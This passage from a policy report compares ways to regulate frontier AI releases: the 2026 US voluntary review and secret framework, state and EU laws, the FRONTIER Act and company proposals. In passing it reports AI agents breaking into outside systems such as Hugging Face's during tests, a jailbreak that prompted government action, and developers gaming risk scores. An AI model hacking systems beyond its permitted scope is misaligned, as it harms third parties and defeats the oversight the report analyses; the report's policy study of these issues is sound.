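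The statement resembles the FDA's letters to crop developers in that the government declines to approve the product and leaves the responsibility with the company. But a reader of the FDA's letter learns that a team of specialists examined the developer's summary and has no further questions. The White House statement would be just as accurate whether the testers were satisfied, still had serious doubts or disagreed with one another. Anyone deciding whether to use GPT-5.6 could learn that CAISI had tested it, but not what the tests covered, what they found or what OpenAI changed. CAISI was unlikely to publish those details. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, a week after Trump signed the order, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

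The voluntary review was hard to challenge because it produced no decision. OpenAI could not have appealed against a request, and a critic who thought the release too hasty would have had no approval to contest. The old chemicals law had the same effect when the EPA let a solvent onto the market by allowing 90 days to pass, but in that case everybody knew the deadline and what would happen when it arrived.

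### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold classified, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" a document to the world merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

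The next day officials showed it to representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies had been relying on memory since.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meeting and described it to Axios in August. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The government must keep a model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Various officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intend to release.

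Starting the tests just before release makes sense, because a company may change an earlier version so much that the results no longer apply. But some of the worst incidents of the summer involved models that companies were still testing. Shortly before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The best-known break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that begins just before release is too late to prevent such an incident, and the framework reportedly has no process for companies to report one publicly.

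Three people familiar with the policy said it exempts *open-weight models*, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. At the meeting, officials said they were considering whether to include open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

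There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models were less capable than the best American closed ones, and many of the strongest come from China, whose companies have little reason to volunteer. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which does not interest China. But if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn the model. A review before release would have been the government's only chance to act, and the framework would not have provided that review.

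### Objections to the secrecy

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) was among the first reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, responded that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook" (Fortune, 2026). Companies left out of the discussions complained that they knew little about the review, and some might not volunteer for it as a result, according to Semafor.

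In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the review framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows what the reviewers want can prepare months ahead.

The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from them. Tillipman accepts this but argues that it does not justify hiding the standard or leaving companies with no way to contest a designation. The administration could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the names of the responsible officials without revealing any test questions.

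The Trump administration had not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It still had not done so by mid-October, when Conner listed what was still unknown, including whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding information about the framework.

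### Who has the staff to do the testing

CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan. That estimate covers more than testing before release, so the reviews alone may require less. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a count of six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, several reviews would overlap if each took 30 days.

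The executive order provided no new money. It also gave the NSA the power to designate models, although CAISI had the testing agreements and most of the experience with companies. Tillipman thinks choosing the NSA was a mistake. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers, but CAISI belongs to an agency whose job is to write standards that the public can read. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the testing methods and let accredited outside firms run many of the tests, while the NSA contributed classified information about threats.

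### A "morally binding" commitment

At the end of September, after the summer's break-ins, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They also promised outside evaluations and an independent board committee to review reports on these controls.

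The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and said it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start.

The Joint Commitment relies on the companies and their evaluators, whereas the June order relied on government testers. It is closest to self-certification, with a promise of third-party checks but no certificate required before release. The *New York Times* reported at about the same time that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing and that staff warnings about security had gone unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal committee might have taken up those warnings, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

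### Licensing without a licensing law

The administration says in its defence that it has worked with companies by consent. It has not used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law under which Biden had required AI companies to disclose information, and it has disclaimed any power to license. OpenAI's experience partly supports this defence. Altman called the talks "a very productive process" and expected the next one to go more smoothly. A delay of 13 days is also much shorter than the months or years that drug and chemical companies wait.

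The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. In its view, the government now determines which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly names one party's national committee, but not the other's, as a trusted partner before an election. It has no evidence that this has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government could tell whether it was.

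Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. A court temporarily blocked that label. When the Commerce Department then shut down Anthropic's models without publishing a reason, observers could not tell whether the shutdown was a security measure or retaliation. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the shutdown arbitrary and objects that it came after release, which disrupted customers everywhere.

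The claim that the voluntary review amounts to de facto licensing rests on two releases in June 2026, so it describes that month better than a settled system. The best evidence against it would be a company that declined a review, released a powerful closed model and suffered no consequences. While the framework and the designations remain secret, outsiders may not be able to recognise such a case.

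Tillipman predicted in June that pressure would also come from government spending. An agency could give bidders extra credit if their AI model has been through the review, and later refuse to consider any model that has not. Federal security checks for cloud computing developed similarly. They began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and were eventually written into law. Contractors would pass the demand on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer with no government contract of its own. Tillipman did not report that agencies had begun to do this.

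Many critics want Congress to replace the voluntary review with a statute. On the night it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would benefit from rules it had helped to write (*AI leaders beg*, 2026). Trump has opposed federal legislation, and by early December Congress had not written the review into law.

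Others want less review of any kind. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on open models, arguing that such models increase competition and help defenders. Supporters and opponents of regulation both object to the secrecy, but a published framework would satisfy only some of them.

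### The six questions

The six questions from the start have different answers for the order as written and for the events that followed it.

| | Under the order | In June and July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the maker tell the regulator? | No | No, but Anthropic and OpenAI both did so before launch |
| Who produces the evidence? | The developer provides the model; the government tests it | Companies, CAISI and outside testers; the Commerce Department reportedly acted on one jailbreak |
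| Who judges it? | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered; the developer decides whether to release it | The Commerce Department for Anthropic; for OpenAI, the company after talks with several agencies |
| What happens by default? | The model goes ahead | GPT-5.6 waited 13 days for wide release; Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks |
| What does a letter or silence mean in law? | Nothing | A letter barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models; OpenAI's "green light" had no legal force |
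| What can the regulator do after release? | Whatever other laws allow | The Commerce Department used export controls, on a doubtful legal basis |

During the Anthropic episode, the burden of proof shifted to the company. On 12 June the government acted on evidence that it had described to Anthropic only orally. Anthropic then had to add safeguards and make promises about its conduct to get its models back. An applicant for a drug licence has to prove more, but knows this before the first trial and can read the rules. After two weeks of meetings, OpenAI believes it knows what officials will want next time. A developer that was not invited to the White House in August has no rules to read and no experience of such meetings.

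## AI laws and proposals, from filing to licensing

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws makes a developer wait for a government decision before releasing a model. Several bills and proposals go further. Some would have private firms check a developer's safeguards, others would have the government test models, and a few would require a licence.

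### Filing without approval

California came first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The act applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage.

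California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up ways to receive risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents.

The office can read what it receives, but it cannot delay a release or order a model off the market. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements, or breaks its own framework. The developer decides which commitments to include in that framework.

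The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same core template as California's law after amendments in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state.

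The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

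Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which several American companies have signed. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a *model report* that describes the model and its tests and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although in some cases a company may send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not approve the report, and its staff may not start reading it until the model is already in use.

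But the Commission has much more power after release than California does. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can use these powers only if it learns of a problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report one, which involved RubyGems, a service for distributing software. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the other, a breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason.

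### Auditors chosen by the developer

Illinois added outside checks to California's model. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

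The developer picks the auditor and pays for the audit. According to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Audits begin in 2028, and fines reach $3 million for repeat violations.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. TÜV Rheinland likewise audited PIP's procedures without testing its breast implants. The audits also happen on a fixed schedule, so a developer could release a model and replace it with another before the next audit.

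### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would also have somebody judge whether the framework is good enough. It would require transparency reports at release from all frontier developers and annual compliance audits for large ones. "Very large" developers would also have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

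The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. It would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. If the verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate.

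A developer could release a model without waiting for any of this, and could reject the verifier's advice. The bill would fine companies that fail to respond or that mislead the department, but it contains no separate penalty for rejecting the advice. The developer would still have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

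The developer would choose its verifier from the licensed bodies and would presumably pay it, although the bill leaves the detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the department. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which may be difficult for a firm whose only customers are AI companies.

The bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Under such a rule, the women who sued TÜV in France could not have won by showing that its auditors were careless.

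Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, warns that companies may go "evaluator shopping" for whoever will ask the least of them. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggests a common industry fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. These measures would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the company choose its evaluator.

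### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that its developer uses only internally. A provisional order could take effect immediately and would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and issue a decision within 30 days. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

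After that, the secretary could issue a 90-day final order and renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for ten years.

Courts could review a final order but generally not a provisional one. If the secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days, a court might never consider whether it was justified. The government's action against Anthropic in June lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill it could have ended without court review. But the secretary would have had to explain in writing how the jailbreak created a catastrophic risk, which would have been hard if, as Anthropic maintained, the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws.

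The bill would also forbid federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They might still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation of their abilities and safeguards before release. The requirement would begin once CAISI, which would run the evaluations, had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend improvements but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

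CAISI would have a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would therefore have to wait before a release but could then go ahead, as makers of new chemicals could in the United States before 2016. However, the EPA could restrict a chemical during its 90-day review, while CAISI could only advise.

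Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement's force would depend on CAISI's capacity. New models would reach the public untested if CAISI could not keep up with them. The plan's one firmer barrier is that federal agencies could not use frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

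A 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before they could release an advanced AI system. It would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had concluded they were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

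Unlike aircraft certification, the Anthropic framework that accompanied the essay does not make anyone wait for permission. A developer would test its model, publish the results at release, and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review its risk reports. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required documents or evaluations;
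- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic's framework offers legislators two optional safeguards, which they can combine. The agency might have to ask a court for these remedies, and it might not be allowed to rely on its own assessment of the risk. With both safeguards, the agency could do nothing about a model it considered dangerous if the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed with the agency and had followed the procedure.

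In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. It also called for governments and industry to jointly manage the pace of AI, and for the United States to coordinate with China.

Amodei's November outline for legislation gives the government more power than the June framework. It calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Officials could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. They would have to follow a defined procedure that avoided secret and arbitrary decisions. Congress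 would still have to decide whether developers must wait while officials are undecided, because officials could have the power to block a model with or without such a rule.

The outline also suggests a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. The delay would give people time to find problems even if the regulator had no objection. Stanton reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun to wait 14 days.

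### Proposals that would make developers wait

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the September bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and procedures for reviewing models. The pause would continue if Congress was slow to fund the agency or the agency was slow to write its rules.

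Their bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", and no review could make a banned system legal. The definition includes systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part could cover models already in use, depending on how many tasks count as a "broad range".

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 licensing proposal, has no such ban. A developer would need approval before a very large training run and again before release. The first approval matters because a model can cause harm during testing and thieves can steal its weights before release.

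Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they found that this kind of licensing fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. A drug is a definite substance, while developers and customers can keep changing a model. Regulators may also be unable to list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely they are. Several companies may share responsibility for the final product, and a problem in one model can spread to systems built on it. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out licensing, but thought governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

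### Newcomers and slow agencies

Critics argue that licensing would protect the companies already ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face accusations of trying to lock in its dominance. The history of drug regulation gives the critics' argument some support, since far fewer companies introduced new drugs after the 1962 law.

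Supporters reply that their rules would cover only companies that could afford to comply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its framework, would exempt developers with no more than $500 million in AI revenue unless they spend over $1 billion on research and development. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier, and thinks their effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

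High thresholds protect newcomers but can exempt a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to have a verifier only if it exceeds limits on both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $15 billion but had no revenue would not need one. Anthropic's test avoids this because a developer can meet it through either revenue or spending.

The objection that agencies are slow has better evidence behind it, as new chemicals often wait more than a year for an EPA decision. Frontier AI has far fewer applicants. Khan counts roughly five leading laboratories and suggests that government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But each laboratory may release several models a year, and the government would have to compete with the same companies for experts. OpenAI's deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but the review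 is abandoned if the agency needs more time.

### Political misuse and missing standards

A government that can stop a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or reward one it favours. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the June order as evidence that the Trump administration had become willing to exert control over the industry. Opponents of licensing can argue that Congress should not give officials any more power. Supporters can reply that the government acted without a licensing law, and that a statute could require published reasons and court review. The strength of the supporters' argument depends on the safeguards in the bill, and the FRONTIER Act's are weak during the first 45 days.

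These plans also lack an agreed safety standard. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", and that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. The FRONTIER Act's test resembles the one for medicines, but while the FDA can compare patients in a trial, nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model would help cause a catastrophe.

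Supporters can point out that drug regulation also began more than two decades before Congress required controlled studies. But a regulator with a vague standard can refuse almost anything, which makes political misuse easier.

### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, which make up most of the three state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would also override state laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, supports a single federal law, arguing that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

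OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI was ready, neither system would work in the meantime. Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state laws only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the subjects it covers.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment makes it difficult for American officials to require people to get permission before they speak. Courts call such a requirement a *prior restraint* and presume it unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film licensing board, the Supreme Court held that censors must decide quickly, go to court themselves if they want to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there.

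These rules would apply to AI licensing only if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court treated export licensing of encryption source code as a prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code and learn from it. A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

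The objection is probably strongest against a rule requiring permission to publish weights, which resembles the encryption case. It is weaker against a licence to train a model, since training is closer to an industrial process. Legislators could reduce the risk by regulating dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, rather than opinions. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government at the hearing, as *Freedman* would require, but it makes the developer start the court case and delays the developer's access to a judge.

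Filing laws also face a First Amendment problem, because they force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. California can argue that SB 53 differs because it concerns product safety, but a developer could still challenge the law.

The president also needs authority from Congress to create a licensing system. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance. A general trade or export law might not be clear enough to support compulsory approval of AI models, but a statute written for the purpose would remove this objection.

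The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though members can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto any bill they passed.

### The six questions

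| | Must the maker tell the regulator? | Who produces the evidence? | Who judges it? | What happens by default? | What does a letter or silence mean in law? | What can the regulator do after release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Developer | Developer | Model goes ahead | Nothing | Seek fines for breaking the law |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes | Developer | Developer first; the Commission may evaluate | Model goes ahead | Nothing | Test, restrict or recall the model; fine the developer |
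| SB 315 | Yes | Developer | Developer; an auditor checks that it followed its framework | Model goes ahead | Nothing | Seek fines for breaking the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Developer; the government for an emergency order | Developer; a licensed verifier assesses the largest companies | Model goes ahead | Silence means nothing; an emergency order is binding | Suspend the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods |
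| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | Developer and CAISI | CAISI advises; developer decides | Model waits until the deadline, then goes ahead | CAISI's findings are advice; silence at the deadline lets the model proceed | Penalise breaches of safety and reporting duties |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | Developer and evaluator | Developer and evaluator; an agency looks for listed violations | Model goes ahead | Nothing | Seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on models in use |
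| Amodei's November outline | Yes | Developer and outside testers | Testers; the government may block | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | Receive incident reports; other powers left to Congress |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Yes, once the agency exists | Left to the new agency | New agency | Model waits | Silence is a bar | Enforce the ban; other powers left to the agency's rules |
| *Certified Safe* | Yes | Developer | Regulator | Model waits | Approval is permission; silence is a bar | Continue to monitor the model |

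## Which failures each arrangement invites

Most of the failures in food, crops, chemicals, medical devices, drugs and aircraft had one of seven causes. Every arrangement is exposed to several of these causes, but some are much more likely under one arrangement than another.

| Cause | Arrangements that most invite it | Where it happened | Remedy tried or proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator never hears of the product | Self-certification, voluntary consultation | Tara flour | Compulsory notices, which the FDA has proposed |
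| The maker picks the judge | Self-certification, third-party certification | GRAS panels, PIP breast implants | Tighter control of certifiers, surprise visits, rotating auditors |
| The deadline passes | Notification | New chemicals before 2016 | A required decision before manufacture |
| People read silence or a letter as approval | Notification, voluntary consultation | GPT-5.6 | Disclaimers, published files |
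| Nobody can enforce the conditions | Licensing for some uses only | StarLink | No approval for animal feed alone |
| The agency delays, is captured or refuses for political reasons | Licensing | Drug lag, the queue for new chemicals | Fees for more staff, target dates, court review |
| The licence rests on the maker's word | Licensing | Boeing 737 MAX | Duties to disclose, closer control of delegated staff |

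### Unknown products and hand-picked judges

Self-certification and voluntary consultation both allow a company to sell a product the regulator has never heard of, such as tara flour. A duty to notify is the obvious remedy, but a company that never assessed its product's safety may well skip the notice too.

When a company chooses who reviews its evidence, the reviewer has a reason to please the company. This conflict does more damage in third-party certification than on GRAS panels for food ingredients, because a certificate lets the product onto the market and people outside the company rely on that certificate. The EU's reforms after the PIP breast implant scandal made it harder for companies to deceive or befriend auditors. Anthropic has suggested assigning AI evaluators at random, but the EU doesn't do this for its auditors, nor does the FDA for GRAS panelists.

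### Deadlines and silence

Under notification, a product goes through if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. Congress ended this for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016 by requiring a decision first. But reviewers still had too little time, which led to long queues at the EPA and possibly to rushed approvals at the FDA.

Silence and no-objection letters can also mislead people who took no part in the review. OpenAI's talk of a green light for GPT-5.6 could have had this effect. Food manufacturers find the FDA's letters reassuring despite its disclaimers. Publishing the company's evidence helps more than a disclaimer, because a buyer's own toxicologist can then see the same evidence as the reviewers.

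### Conditions that nobody can enforce

A licence that allows one use and forbids another works only if people can keep the two uses separate. Farmers and grain traders could not do this with StarLink, a genetically modified corn approved for animal feed but not for human food, so the EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone. An AI developer can enforce limits on use against customers who run a model through its servers, but if it publishes the weights, a regulator would have to enforce them against everyone with a copy.

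### Agencies that delay, give way or abuse their power

A licensing agency can keep a product off the market by doing nothing, as the drug lag and the queue for new chemicals showed. Fees from drug companies paid for faster reviews, but Congress tied the money to target dates that may have hurried some approvals.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal that borrows from financial regulation, describes how concentrated industries capture their regulators by lobbying, hiring former officials and shaping the wording of rules. It adds that proposals for governing AI rarely address the opposite danger, that the regulator itself is the threat. Licensing is the most exposed to both dangers, because a captured agency's approval falsely reassures the public and a hostile agency can ruin a company by refusing it a licence. Lighter systems are also open to political interference, since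 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that had needed no licence.

Precise criteria make favouritism harder, because officials have to justify a refusal against a known test, but they also let companies work on passing the test instead of making the product safer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* identifies this as the most structurally important way its own scheme could fail, since AI companies would have direct incentives to improve their risk scores without reducing the risk to match. It suggests scoring rules that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, publication of both the company's own score and a standardised one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

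### Licences that rest on the maker's word

The FAA licensed the 737 MAX largely on findings by Boeing employees. A licence granted this way depends on the maker's honesty as much as self-certification does, and it can also lead passengers to think the government checked everything itself.

Congress has since made aircraft manufacturers disclose more to the FAA, but disclosure requirements do little to stop a company that is willing to lie, as PIP was. To catch such a company, a regulator needs evidence the company does not control, such as samples bought from a shop or reports from doctors.

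### A calculation for an undecided regulator

Both notification and licensing need a rule for when the regulator can't decide in time. Whether the product should go ahead or wait depends on how much harm would come from releasing an unsafe product and from delaying a safe one. The following illustration uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

- *p* is the chance that the product is unsafe.
- *h* is the harm an unsafe product does each month until its withdrawal, after *t* months.
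- *I* is the harm that withdrawal cannot undo.
- *b* is the monthly benefit of a safe product.
- *d* is the number of months that a review would delay it.

If the regulator lets the product go ahead, the expected harm is *p*(*ht* + *I*). If it makes the product wait, people lose an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*bd*. Release is therefore better when

*p*(*ht* + *I*) < (1 − *p*)*bd*.

Suppose the product has a 1% chance of being unsafe, so *p* = 0.01. Let *h* = 5, *t* = 12, *b* = 1 and *d* = 6.

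| Irreversible harm (*I*) | Expected harm from release | Expected benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 | Release |
| 534 | 0.01 × 594 = 5.94 | 5.94 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 0.01 × 1,060 = 10.6 | 5.94 | Wait |

The regulator is equally unsure about the product in all three rows. With no irreversible harm, release is better than waiting unless the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. With *I* = 1,000, waiting is better even if the chance is only 0.6%.

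The example also shows when a regulator can rely on its power to withdraw a product. If it could do so after one month instead of twelve, the expected harm in the first row would fall from 0.6 to 0.05. In the last row it would barely change, from 10.6 to 10.05, because nearly all of the harm is irreversible. Even in that row, release is better than waiting if the review takes longer than about 10.7 months.

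### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but the rules affect how hard companies look for danger. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and finding out whether it is harmful. The regulator can act only after release, when it can investigate, fine the firm if it has proof of harm, or ban the product, in some cases without proof.

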